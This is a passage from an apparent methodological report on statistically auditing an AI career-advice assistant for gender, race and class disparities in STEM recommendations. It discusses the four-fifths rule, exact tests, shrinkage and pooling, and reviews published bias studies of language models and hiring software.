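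The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises along the list. With seven tests, the limits are 0.7%, 1.4%, 2.1% and so on up to 5%. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit, then flags that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. This limits the expected share of flags that are false, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false flag. Benjamini–Hochberg is the better choice if a flag only leads someone to read conversations, because an occasional false flag then does little harm.

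Anzenberg and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.62 ± 0.084 for R1's ratio. The formula for that interval suits two groups chosen in advance, but these two were picked from 14 because their rates were the lowest and highest. Some of the gap between groups picked this way is usually due to chance, so the true ratio is probably higher than 0.62.

### Leaving small groups out

The agencies dealt with the smallest groups mainly by excusing employers from assessing adverse impact on any group that made up less than 2% of the labor force or workforce, though employers still had to keep records on everyone. Under Local Law 144, an auditor may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must justify the omission and still give the category's size and selection rate.

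A group's share of applicants is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is, as the city's own examples show. In one, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Two of the combined categories have only four people each, but that is 2.4% of the total, so the auditor has to calculate their ratios. Ten of the 14 combinations have ratios below 0.8, although the ratio for women as a whole is 0.82. In the larger example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women, and it is based on 7 selections out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Those 17 women are 0.7% of applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio.

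The cut-off works no better for large companies. An audit of a chatbot with a million users could leave out a group of 19,000 people, even though a group that size is more than large enough for a precise estimate.

Minimum counts make more sense because precision depends on how many people and recommendations there are. According to DCI Consulting, the OFCCP used an exact test when there were fewer than 30 people in total and fewer than five in each group. Ferrara and colleagues also use 30, but apply it to each of four counts: people with and without the favorable outcome, inside the group and outside it. The nonbinary users fall short of that minimum because 7 received a STEM recommendation and 17 did not.

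In both cases, the minimum determines which statistical method to use, and the group stays in the analysis. Deleting every group below the minimum would leave the auditor with no findings on nonbinary users, and a reader might take the omission to mean that the assistant treats them well. Publishing the 7 and the 24, with a note that they are too few to support a ratio, is more informative. The auditor can also read all 24 conversations in an afternoon.

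Weighting gaps by group size can hide small groups' gaps just as effectively. Ferrara and colleagues discuss a measure that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population. In the invented audit, nonbinary users are nine percentage points behind everyone else and women are eight points behind. After weighting, the women's score is about 40 times that of nonbinary users. Ferrara and colleagues quote Gohar and Cheng's objection that such weighting may fail to protect small groups even from severe unfairness.

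### Exact tests

For small counts, Fisher's exact test calculates the probability that repeated random draws would only estimate. In the invented audit, 511 of the 1,224 men and nonbinary users received STEM recommendations. If those recommendations were assigned at random, the 24 nonbinary users would get seven or fewer 14.6% of the time. Doubling that to allow for gaps in either direction gives a p-value of 0.29.

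Fisher's test finds too few significant gaps because the number of STEM recommendations has to be a whole number. If five of the 24 had received one, the p-value would be 0.054, just above the 0.05 threshold. With four, it would be 0.017. No result falls in between, so the test raises false alarms much less often than the intended 5% of the time.

The mid-p version corrects for this by counting only half the probability of the observed result. The chance of exactly seven recommendations is 7.8%, so the 14.6% becomes 10.7% and the p-value falls from 0.29 to 0.21. With five recommendations, the p-value falls from 0.054 to 0.036, which is significant.

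Collins and Morris advised against using Fisher's test for adverse impact because it was too conservative and had much less power than the ordinary *z* test. They found that the *z* test performed reasonably well except in extremely small samples. Biddle and Morris (2011) observed in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact* that Fisher's test had nonetheless become the common choice for small samples. A statistics guide from the BMJ recommends mid-p, a more powerful version of Fisher's test. For the nonbinary users, mid-p and the *z* test both give a p-value of 0.21, so an auditor could use either.

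A similar adjustment exists for confidence intervals. May's *Using Confidence Intervals with a Small Sample Size Adjustment* found in simulations that adding 0.5 improved intervals for the impact ratio in small samples. Adding 0.5 to each group's counts of STEM recommendations and users changes the interval for nonbinary users from 0.37–1.30 to 0.40–1.33. The adjustment matters more when a group has received no STEM recommendations, because the unadjusted formula then requires the logarithm of zero.

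More powerful tests can detect slightly smaller gaps, but they can't make up for having too few users. Even with mid-p values, a group of 24 users has to receive STEM recommendations at about half the men's rate before the gap is statistically significant.

### Merging groups and pooling data

Auditors often combine small groups into a category such as "other". Suppose an assistant recommends STEM to 6 of 30 people in one group, 15 of 30 in another, and 42% of men. The two groups' ratios to the men's rate are 0.48 and 1.19. Merged, they have a rate of 35% and a ratio of 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold, so the audit no longer flags the first group. Herlihy and colleagues warn that both merging and excluding groups can hide harm to people at the intersections. Merging is reasonable if the auditor has good reason to expect the assistant to treat the groups alike and decides to merge them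 before seeing their rates.

When numbers are too small to be reliable, Section 4(D) suggests pooling data over time, which keeps the group intact. If the invented audit covered one month, a year of similar months would include 288 nonbinary users. At the same rates, the interval for their ratio would narrow to about 0.58–0.83, which would rule out equal rates but not a true ratio slightly above 0.8. This assumes that each month brings different users and that the company doesn't change the assistant much during the year.

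Pooling data from several periods can also create a gap that didn't exist in any of them. In an example from Mitratech, men and women pass a test at equal rates in both 2017 and 2018, but their combined rates for the two years differ.

| Year | Men | Men passing | Women | Women passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) | 1.00 |
| 2018 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 1.00 |
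| Combined | 500 | 220 (44%) | 200 | 70 (35%) | 0.80 |

The combined ratio is 0.795 before rounding, so the four-fifths rule flags it. Most of the men took the test in the year when it was easier to pass. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern in every part of it. A career audit could produce the same result if a company updated its assistant to recommend STEM less often just as more women began using it.

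The Mantel-Haenszel method avoids this by comparing people within each period before combining the results. For each period, the auditor calculates two quantities:

A = women's recommendations × number of men ÷ everyone in the period

B = men's recommendations × number of women ÷ everyone in the period

The combined ratio is the sum of the A values divided by the sum of the B values. In Mitratech's example, A is 50 × 400 ÷ 500 = 40 for 2017 and 20 × 100 ÷ 200 = 10 for 2018. The B values are also 40 and 10, so the ratio is 50 ÷ 50, or 1. The same calculation works for a persona audit that pools several types of request, with one pair of values for each type.

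The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is an average, so it could be close to 1 even if the assistant favored women on some requests and men on others. Mitratech therefore advises pooling only if the gap consistently runs in the same direction.

That check is too strict for very small groups. Suppose there are 24 nonbinary users each month and their true ratio is 0.8. By chance, they would still have a higher rate than men in about one month in seven, and a year without such a month would be unusual. An auditor who refused to pool months whenever the direction changed could rarely do so for the smallest groups, which need it most. A better check is whether the ratios vary more from month to month than chance would explain.

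### Shrinkage

A very high or very low rate in a small group usually owes something to luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each group's rate toward the overall rate, more strongly the fewer its users. One simple version adds imaginary users to every group, all with the overall rate:

adjusted rate = (group's STEM recommendations + imaginary users × overall rate) ÷ (group's users + imaginary users)

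Statisticians call the imaginary users a prior. The overall STEM recommendation rate in the invented audit is 38%, so a prior of 50 users includes 19 with STEM recommendations. Adding this prior to the 24 nonbinary users, 7 of whom received STEM recommendations, gives an adjusted rate of (7 + 19) ÷ (24 + 50), or 35%.

| Group | Measured rate | Adjusted rate | Weight on the group's own data | Ratio before | Ratio after |
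|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.0% | 41.8% | 96% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 34.0% | 34.2% | 96% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Nonbinary users | 29.2% | 35.1% | 32% | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The nonbinary users' ratio is no longer below 0.8 and is now slightly higher than the women's, while the results for men and women barely change.

On average, this kind of adjustment brings estimates closer to the truth. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they test whether a drug works equally well in 10 to 30 subgroups of a trial. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which shrinkage had substantially lower error than separate estimates, and evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrinkage can predict results better.

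The most serious objection to shrinkage is that it can hide harm to the groups that are easiest to overlook. It replaces missing evidence about nonbinary users with evidence about men and women, who make up 99% of the users in the overall rate. That assumes much of what the audit is supposed to test. With this prior, the four-fifths rule could never flag a group of six. Even if none of the six received a STEM recommendation, their adjusted rate would be 34% and their ratio 0.81.

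An auditor could also manipulate the result through the size of the prior. A prior worth 10 users would leave the nonbinary users' ratio flagged at about 0.76, while any prior worth 24 or more would remove the flag. A method called empirical Bayes estimates a suitable size from how much the groups' rates vary beyond chance, but three groups are far too few for that. So the auditor should choose the prior before seeing the results, or show how the ratio changes with different priors.

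The auditor can better answer the objection by reporting the probability that the true ratio is below 0.8, instead of a single adjusted ratio. With the prior worth 50 users, that probability is about 40% for the nonbinary users, compared with 67% when the auditor starts with no view. The chance that their true rate is below the men's is about 88% in both cases. A 40% chance of a large gap is a good reason to collect more data, but a reader who saw only the adjusted ratio of 0.84 might think the assistant had passed. Because the 40% depends on the choice of prior, the auditor should publish the 67% as well.

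For combined groups, an auditor can shrink each estimate toward a prediction based on the group's characteristics instead of toward the overall rate. Herlihy and colleagues make these predictions with a regression. If women's rate is eight points lower than men's and Black users' is four points lower than other users', the model might first predict a rate for Black women 12 points below that of men who are not Black. A separate term for each combination allows the final estimate to differ from the sum of the two gaps, and a penalty keeps these terms small unless there is enough evidence for them. In tests on medical and speech recognition data, the method was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups, and sometimes more accurate than simpler forms of shrinkage.

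The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe discrimination against Black women that neither race nor sex could explain alone. In the regression, that discrimination would appear in the terms for combinations of groups. The penalty shrinks these terms most when the groups are small, so the audit could understate the discrimination. The method also helps less with nonbinary users as a whole, because they are not a combination of other groups with known rates. It could help with Black nonbinary users, but only if the audit had enough data on other nonbinary users.

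Ferrara and colleagues avoid borrowing information from other groups. When any of their four counts is below 30, they use a Bayesian method whose prior has only as much weight as data from a few people. For the nonbinary users, this method gives a range from about 23 percentage points below everyone else's rate to 11 points above it. In one experiment, they audited 20 random samples of criminal defendants' records. For one small group, a fixed threshold of ten points flagged a gap in about half the samples, while their intervals led to the same conclusion in every sample. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) sets out the same framework.

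These intervals accurately show how uncertain an estimate from 24 users is. But Ferrara and colleagues declare a violation only when the interval excludes a difference of zero, so an assistant could treat a small group badly for years without an auditor ever finding a violation. When the interval is this wide, the audit should report it without a verdict.

### Equal groups in a persona audit

An auditor who writes the prompts can send as many from nonbinary personas as from male ones. Local Law 144 similarly lets an audit use test data when there is too little real data for statistical significance. If eight groups all had a true rate of 30% and the auditor collected 1,000 independent answers for each, the four-fifths rule would raise a false flag less than 5% of the time.

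The supply of names still limits how many independent answers an audit can collect. An audit with 40 names for each of 14 combinations of gender and race would need 560 names. Nonbinary personas need an explicit statement such as "I'm nonbinary", so the limit for them is the number of natural ways to say that. If answers to the same wording had a correlation of 0.05, ten wordings would give the equivalent of at most 200 independent answers, however many answers the audit collected.

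A persona audit with equal numbers in each group would still not explain the nonbinary users' figure of 0.69, which may have come from what they asked for or from chance.

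## What published audits show when read against the rule

Several research teams have audited the careers and degrees that language models suggest to different groups. Most of them report average scores, statistical distances or sample answers instead of recommendation rates, so there is little direct evidence on the impact ratio for STEM advice. Nearly all the studies are persona audits, which give little idea of the ratio a company would find among its real users. Hiring research has better data, including a study of 4 million real applications, but judging an applicant for a job is different from suggesting a career.

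### Gender and STEM advice

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, one of the earlier studies, Due, Das and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) a child's first name and age and asked for ten things the child could become. For each age they used ten popular girls' names and ten boys' names, with eight lists per name, and they ran the study in English, Danish, Catalan and Hindi. ChatGPT suggested significantly more STEM careers for boys' names in all four languages. One list for a 15-year-old named Aiden had eight STEM careers, while one for a 15-year-old named Isabella had two.

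The paper gives average counts only for a pilot with two names. Over ten lists each, Anna averaged 2.4 STEM suggestions and John averaged 3.6. The four-fifths rule would flag the resulting ratio of 0.67 (interval about 0.48 to 0.93). But the interval accounts only for variation between lists, and Anna may not be typical of girls' names. The ratio also depends on the counting rule. In the main study, all 160 English lists for ten-year-olds included astronaut, so if astronaut counts as STEM, the any-item rule gives those lists a ratio of exactly 1.

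Due and colleagues also tried adding a favorite subject to the prompt. When the prompt said the child liked mathematics, all ten suggestions were in mathematics. They left such details out of the main study because the lists became too specific to compare by counting. The gap they found therefore describes ChatGPT's suggestions when the prompt didn't mention the child's interests.

The best recent evidence comes from *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with prompts in Italian. Students who describe themselves as undecided in Italian have to write either *indeciso* or *indecisa*, so they reveal a gender without meaning to. This makes the cue more natural than a stated name. Each prompt asked for five degree courses and mentioned no interests. Overall, the models recommended STEM less often when the prompt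 used feminine forms.

Benedetto and colleagues gave each list 5 points for a STEM course in first place, 4 for one in second place and so on, for a maximum of 15. Dividing the score by 15 gives a rank-weighted share. They don't report the average scores, but they report the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average change in scores that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. The two groups' averages can't differ by more than this distance, so it limits how low the impact ratio can be.

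| Wording of the prompt | Distance between masculine and feminine lists | Largest possible gap in rank-weighted share | Ratio can be below 0.8 only if the masculine average is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a student" | 0.50 | 3 percentage points | 2.5 |
| "My son/daughter" | 0.57 | 4 percentage points | 2.9 |
| "You are a student" | 2.62 | 17 percentage points | 13.1 |

Masculine lists rarely scored below about 4, so the first two wordings should pass the four-fifths rule. The third would almost certainly fail. If nearly all the score changes were decreases for feminine prompts, the ratio would be below 0.8 unless the masculine lists averaged more than 13.1 out of 15. That would require almost every course to be in STEM, but the models often recommended economics.

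The researchers take the difference between wordings as a sign that training has suppressed the stereotypes without removing them. That is plausible, but the third wording told the model that it was a student and asked which courses it was considering, so the model was playing a young woman instead of advising one. An auditor who wants to know what advice users receive should give more weight to the first wording.

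The any-item rule would not flag the gap in the combined results for all three wordings. About 7% of the feminine lists scored 0 or 1, and only a score of 0 means no STEM courses. At least about 93% of the feminine lists therefore included a STEM course, so the ratio cannot be much below 0.93.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) is one of the few studies that report usable rates, though for stereotypically male occupations instead of STEM ones. A model wrote career essays about male and female subjects. Under neutral instructions, it gave a stereotypically male occupation to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women, a ratio of 1. The percentages are consistent with 77 essays per gender, which would make the interval for the ratio 0.80 to 1.25. Under deliberately biased instructions, the rates were 54.5% for men and zero for women, a ratio of 0 with an interval reaching up to about 0.19.

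The paper also calls the neutral result biased, because the model gave hardly anyone a stereotypically female occupation. An impact ratio cannot detect this, since the model treated men and women alike. The ratio would also be 1 for an assistant that told every user to become a software engineer. The paper describes stereotyped recommendations as "over five times more likely" under the biased instructions, but this is an odds ratio. The rates were 74% and 35%, so such recommendations were about twice as likely.

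Some of the largest differences involve transgender users. In one experiment, Shailya and colleagues gave only the student's gender in the prompt and reported the program each model recommended most often.

| Model | Men | Women | Transgender users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Computer science | Data science | Gender studies |
| Mistral 7B | Computer science | Computer science | Social work |
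| Gemma 7B | Business administration in economics | Business administration | Gender studies |

A STEM count based on these programs alone would show no gap between men and women, and a very large one for transgender users of Llama and Mistral. But in the fuller results, men got more engineering programs and women got more social science. Women and transgender users still got many social policy programs even when the prompt described a strong engineering background. That conflicts with the mathematics example from ChatGPT, where the stated interest determined the whole list. All three models are small, which may partly explain the difference.

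Other evidence consists only of examples. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) added a gender to real questions from Reddit, including one from a Target team leader who wanted a better-paid job. In its examples, men got more recommendations for technical and research jobs than women did. Selected examples cannot be used to calculate a rate, but they show that real questions contain much more detail than most audit prompts.

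### Race, class and nationality

Direct evidence on race is even scarcer. *Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Smith and the Institute for Advancing Computing Education. ChatGPT was more likely to recommend STEM majors to Hispanic and Asian students than to Black or White students with identical academic profiles. The difference was statistically significant, but the summary gives no rates, so the ratio between groups could be above or below four-fifths.

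In a much larger study of school counseling in general, *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) collected 243,000 answers from six models, including GPT-5.2. They wrote 900 descriptions of students and made 15 versions of each, 14 with a label such as "low-income" or a combination of race and gender, and a control that said only "a student". The model acted as a school counselor and chose one of four answers, which the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

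The widest gaps were between social classes. When the description contained only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control in graduation planning, and affluent students scored 0.39 above it. In college counseling, Asian girls and African American girls both scored more than a third of a point above the control. The result for African American girls contrasts with the low expectations that research has found among human teachers.

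None of these scores can show whether a model meets the four-fifths rule. A rise of 0.4 points could mean that 40% of students moved from the second-lowest answer to the next one up, which would leave the share with the top answer unchanged, or that 13% moved from the lowest answer to the highest. An auditor would need the share of each group that received a particular answer, such as a recommendation to attend a good university.

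Adamczyk and colleagues found a smaller gap when the model knew more about the student. The average difference from the control was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with grades and attendance figures. A career audit that uses bare prompts may therefore find a much larger gap than users who describe themselves would experience.

A STEM count can also identify the wrong economic class as disadvantaged. In another of Shailya and colleagues' experiments, the prompt gave only the student's economic class. Llama most often recommended data science to low-class and middle-class students and finance to high-class students, so by a STEM count the richest students were at a disadvantage. But when prompts combined class with gender and nationality, the universities Llama recommended to high-class students had an average prestige score of 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for low-class students.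 For Mistral, the scores were 0.96 and 0.57.

### What hiring audits can add

A hiring model compares a person with a job the person has already chosen, whereas a career adviser helps the person choose. A model could rate male and female engineers equally and still rarely suggest engineering to a girl who had not thought of it. Hiring audits are therefore only indirect evidence about advice, although they usually produce something closer to the selection rates that the four-fifths rule compares.

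*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) had several mid-sized open models choose between men and women for 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal. Men were more likely to get callbacks in male-dominated occupations such as construction, and women in personal care and service. When a model must pick either a man or a woman for each job, the ratio of women's callbacks to men's falls below 0.8 when women get fewer than 44.4% of the callbacks. But a model that picked men for every construction job and women for every care job could have an overall ratio of 1 if there were equal numbers of the two kinds of job.

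Gaebler and colleagues found higher ratings for women in applications for teaching jobs. This does not contradict the studies in which women got less STEM advice. Many people associate teaching with women, so a model could favor women for teaching jobs and still steer them away from engineering. A favorable result from that audit would therefore not show that a company's career assistant was fair.

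Anzenberg and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule directly to hiring models, with error margins. Their employer's product did best by race and by combined group, so outside researchers need to replicate the ranking. Their results for the competing models are still useful because all the models scored the same candidates.

### Four million applications, pooled and by position

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All of the applications went through software from the company pymetrics. The software used no language model. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current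 employees in the role from random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

The company tried to remove adverse impact from each model it built, and its own researchers had found no differences in the pooled data that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result with the pooled data, then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if that group's rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant.

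| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

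The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The paper's headline figure is that 10.62% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants. This is 82 of the 772 positions tested, not a share of all 1,746.

The pooled ratio of 0.90 is an average that hides large differences between positions, and collecting more data would not have changed that. The estimate is already very precise. Its interval, based on roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants, is about 0.896 to 0.905 if the applications were independent. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a tool could recommend only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs and still have equal rates overall.

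The 82 positions attracted 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 26% of the total, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the tool had recommended Black applicants at the highest group's rate in those positions, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, an average gap of 29 percentage points. The same calculation on the pooled data, using the White rate, gives a shortfall of only about 9,000 across all positions.

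The analysis is weakest for positions with few applicants. The researchers left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and about 60% of applicants had not reported it. They argue that their results understate adverse impact because they could not test the excluded positions. They are probably right about the number of positions affected, but the percentage affected could be higher or lower among the excluded positions.

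The minimum of 30 also applies to all groups combined, not to each one. Suppose 28 White and two Black applicants apply for a job, and the tool recommends 20 of the White applicants and neither of the Black ones. The test in the paper gives a *z* of 2.07, which counts as significant. But a random draw of 20 applicants would leave out both Black applicants about 10% of the time. The correction for multiple tests would probably remove a case this weak, and may have removed others like it when it cut the count from 136 to 82.

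Small applicant pools can also hide gaps. The 82 positions averaged 488 applications from Black applicants, while the other positions tested averaged fewer than 170. Adverse impact may have been more common in popular jobs, but a gap is also easier to confirm where more people apply. Some of the other 690 positions may have had similar gaps that the test could not detect.

The choice of reference group makes the ratios by position look slightly worse. Averaged over positions, the ratio was 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.96 for White applicants, who fell below 1 because another group had the highest rate in some positions. Some of the drop from 0.90 to 0.84 therefore comes from comparing Black applicants with whichever group had the highest rate in each position.

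The results for technical jobs were at least as bad. Adverse impact on Black applicants appeared in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions after correction, and in 2 of 8 architecture and engineering positions. The average ratios were 0.81 and 0.65, respectively. Both groups are small, and more than half of the 772 positions had no occupation code, so the study cannot establish that technical jobs were worse than others.

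Women's pooled rate was 55.1% and men's was 55.7%. Testing by position changed little for gender, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. Combining race and gender changed more. Positions with adverse impact on Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, and positions with adverse impact on Black men received 35% of Black men's, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase comes from comparing more groups.

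The study also measured a harm that impact ratios cannot measure. Of the applicants who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where repeated rejections were about as common as chance would predict. In a simulation with the pymetrics models, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, but would have needed only ten if the decisions had been independent. Career advice has a similar problem, because a student who asks the same assistant ten times does not get ten independent opinions.

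Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and they do not claim that any employer broke the law. A flag is only supposed to show which positions need investigation, and their evidence does that. They recommend that regulators and auditors test each position separately, and they note that New York City's guidance for its audit law appears to combine data across positions and employers.

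An auditor of a career assistant could likewise calculate the ratio separately for each kind of request, such as choosing a degree or changing jobs, but each ratio would be less precise. In the invented audit, dividing the men and women evenly among ten kinds of request would leave about 120 men and 115 women in each comparison. Even if the assistant treated everyone alike, the four-fifths rule alone would flag nearly one comparison in five. Bommasani and colleagues could examine hundreds of positions only because they had millions of applications and also required statistical significance.

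### What moves a result across the threshold

In each row of the table, one choice by the auditor or developer puts the ratio on the other side of 0.8.

| What differs | Above 0.8 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, in *Contaminated Collaboration* | Neutral: 1.00 | Biased: 0.00 |
| Wording, in Benedetto and colleagues | "I am a student": at least 0.88 | "You are a student": almost certainly |
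| Model, in Anzenberg and colleagues | DeepSeek's R1, by race: 0.81 | OpenAI's o3-mini, by race: 0.64 |
| Grouping, in Anzenberg and colleagues | R1, by gender: 0.85 | R1, by gender and race: 0.62 |
| Pooling, in Bommasani and colleagues | Black applicants, all positions: 0.90 | Black applicants, architecture and engineering: 0.65 |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. R1's 0.81 by race is so close to the threshold that a slightly different sample could have put it on the other side, whereas its 0.62 is clearly below 0.8 even allowing for the margin of error. The biased instructions in the first row were part of an experiment, and no sensible company would use them, but they show that a developer's hidden instructions can matter more than the model. An auditor should therefore test the finished assistant with its instructions in place.

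Newer models are not reliably better. Benedetto and colleagues found that smaller models generally changed their recommendations more in response to gender, but that Claude 4 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Adamczyk and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 showed a significant difference for only one of the 14 labels, while Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gaps between social classes. DeepSeek's Reasoner remained biased even when it had students' grades, which reduced the other models' bias to near zero. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so these results are a poor guide to what a current assistant would do.

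Even the direction of a gap can change with the model. When Shailya and colleagues gave the models only a nationality, Llama most often suggested international relations to Cuban students and data science or computer science to American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian students. Gemma reversed the pattern, most often suggesting electrical engineering to Cubans and business or policy programs to the other five nationalities.

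An auditor who uses a fixed reference group can easily miss such reversals. If White students were always the reference, the pattern Smith found in ChatGPT would give Hispanic and Asian students ratios above 1 and could give Black students a ratio close to 1. An audit that looked only for ratios below 0.8 would then flag nothing, although Black and White students were getting fewer STEM recommendations than other students with the same academic profiles.

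## Setting the flag and acting on it

The invented audit flags the women's rate, the nonbinary users' rate, both or neither, depending on the decision rule. An auditor who picks the rule after seeing the figures can therefore get almost any result. The rule belongs in a plan written beforehand, along with the definition of STEM, the counting rule, the groups to compare and the reference group.

### Five decision rules

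An auditor could flag any ratio below 0.8, or any gap that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The auditor could also require both conditions, or accept either one. A fifth rule uses the 95% confidence interval for the ratio and has three outcomes:

- Clear the group if the whole interval lies between 0.90 and 1.11.
- Flag the group if the interval excludes 1 and extends outside that range.
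- Otherwise, record that there is not enough data.

The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.9, so the rule treats gaps in either direction alike.

| Rule | Women (0.81, interval 0.73–0.90) | Nonbinary users (0.69, interval 0.37–1.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio alone | No flag | Flag |
| Significance alone | Flag | No flag |
| Both required | No flag | No flag |
| Either sufficient | Flag | Flag |
| Interval | Flag | Not enough data |

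Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and statistical significance means applying the stricter condition in any one comparison. If two groups are the same size and the reference rate is 42%, a ratio of 0.8 becomes statistically significant at about 260 people per group. In smaller groups, the ratio has to be below 0.8 for a shortfall to be significant, so only significance matters. In larger groups, any ratio below 0.8 is significant, so the flag depends only on the ratio. Accepting either condition means applying the more lenient one.

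Legal scholars disagree about whether a gap should have to be large. Peresie wants courts to combine the two tests because, in her account, significance shows that the practice probably caused the gap, and the four-fifths rule shows that the gap is big enough to matter. But in a usage audit, significance isn't enough to show causation, because it can rule out chance but not differences in what people asked for.

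Eissenstat (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, also wants plaintiffs to show practical significance, and suggests a 10% rule as a uniform test for it. She objects that the ruling in the Boston hair-testing case could make employers spend time and money looking for small deviations. She also worries that judges can choose whichever test supports the result they prefer. This is a good reason for an auditor to commit to a rule in advance.

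Tobia, in *Disparate Statistics* (2017), takes the opposite view. Courts use "practical significance" to mean both the size of a gap and how confident one can be that it exists, and Tobia thinks only confidence should matter at the first stage of a case. Title VII requires a plaintiff to show a disparate impact but sets no minimum size. Size becomes relevant when the employer defends the practice, because the practice must be important enough to the job to justify the harm.

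Tobia therefore treats the four-fifths rule as "a ceiling, not a floor". A large gap can be enough for a case to proceed, but a small gap is no reason to dismiss one. A large gap is useful mainly because it is less likely to be due to chance, though in a tiny sample it may well be. If a company's policy accepts both of two white applicants and one of three Black applicants, the ratio is 0.33, but five people are too few to show that the policy caused the gap. Under this approach, an auditor would flag the women's rate but not the nonbinary users'.

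Critics say this would encourage frivolous lawsuits. Tobia replies that small gaps become significant only in large samples. That is a reasonable answer for most employers but not for a chatbot company. With 100,000 users in each group, a gap of half a percentage point can be significant. A chatbot auditor therefore needs to set a minimum gap size, though it can be much smaller than a fifth. The interval rule would clear the half-point gap because its whole interval, 0.970 to 0.997, is within the permitted range.

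Tobia's best argument for keeping the minimum small is that disadvantages compound. If women passed each of three successive stages at 0.93 times the men's rate, they would pass all three at 0.80 times the men's rate.

The interval rule is the best of the five for most audits because it is the only one that distinguishes a small gap from a small sample. Its main drawback is the amount of data needed to clear a group. If an assistant recommends STEM to 42% of both men and women, the auditor needs about 2,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of clearing it. Widening the range to 0.80–1.25 reduces that to about 580, but the rule could then clear a gap of nearly a fifth. An auditor who cannot calculate intervals could flag a group that meets either of the simpler conditions.

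### Missed gaps and needless investigations

Suppose an auditor makes 100 comparisons, each with 100 people per group. In 20 of them the true rates are 30% and 21%, and in the other 80 both are 30%. On average, the ratio alone would flag 14 of the real gaps and 24 comparisons with no gap. A significance test alone would flag 6 real gaps and 4 comparisons with no gap. Using the ratio would find 8 more real gaps but also lead to 20 more needless investigations.

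Whether that is a good trade depends on what an investigation costs. In general, one is worthwhile when

chance of a real problem > cost of investigating ÷ benefit of finding a real problem

If following up takes two days and finding a real problem is worth 20 days of work, the auditor should investigate whenever the chance of a real problem is above 10%. A verdict needs much stronger evidence because no later step will correct it. A wrong verdict could damage the company's reputation or lead it to change fair advice.

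Both results in the invented audit easily pass the 10% test, since the women's true rate is almost certainly below the men's and the nonbinary users' true rate probably is too. Neither result would establish unfair treatment, because the women may have asked for different things and the nonbinary users' lower rate could still be due to chance.

Cherian and Candès (2023) argue in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* that falsely certifying that a model treats a group fairly is worse than falsely flagging the group. They therefore limit the expected share of flags that are false, but for certificates they limit the chance of even one mistake. They tested the flagging method on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using groups defined by race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose members the tool wrongly labeled high-risk at a rate at least five percentage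 points above average, and allowed about 10% of flags to be false. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit by race alone would have missed.

An auditor with many subgroups could do the same, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to flag groups and wider intervals to clear them. With seven comparisons, for example, the auditor could require a group's 99.3% interval to lie within the range before clearing it.

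### What follows a flag

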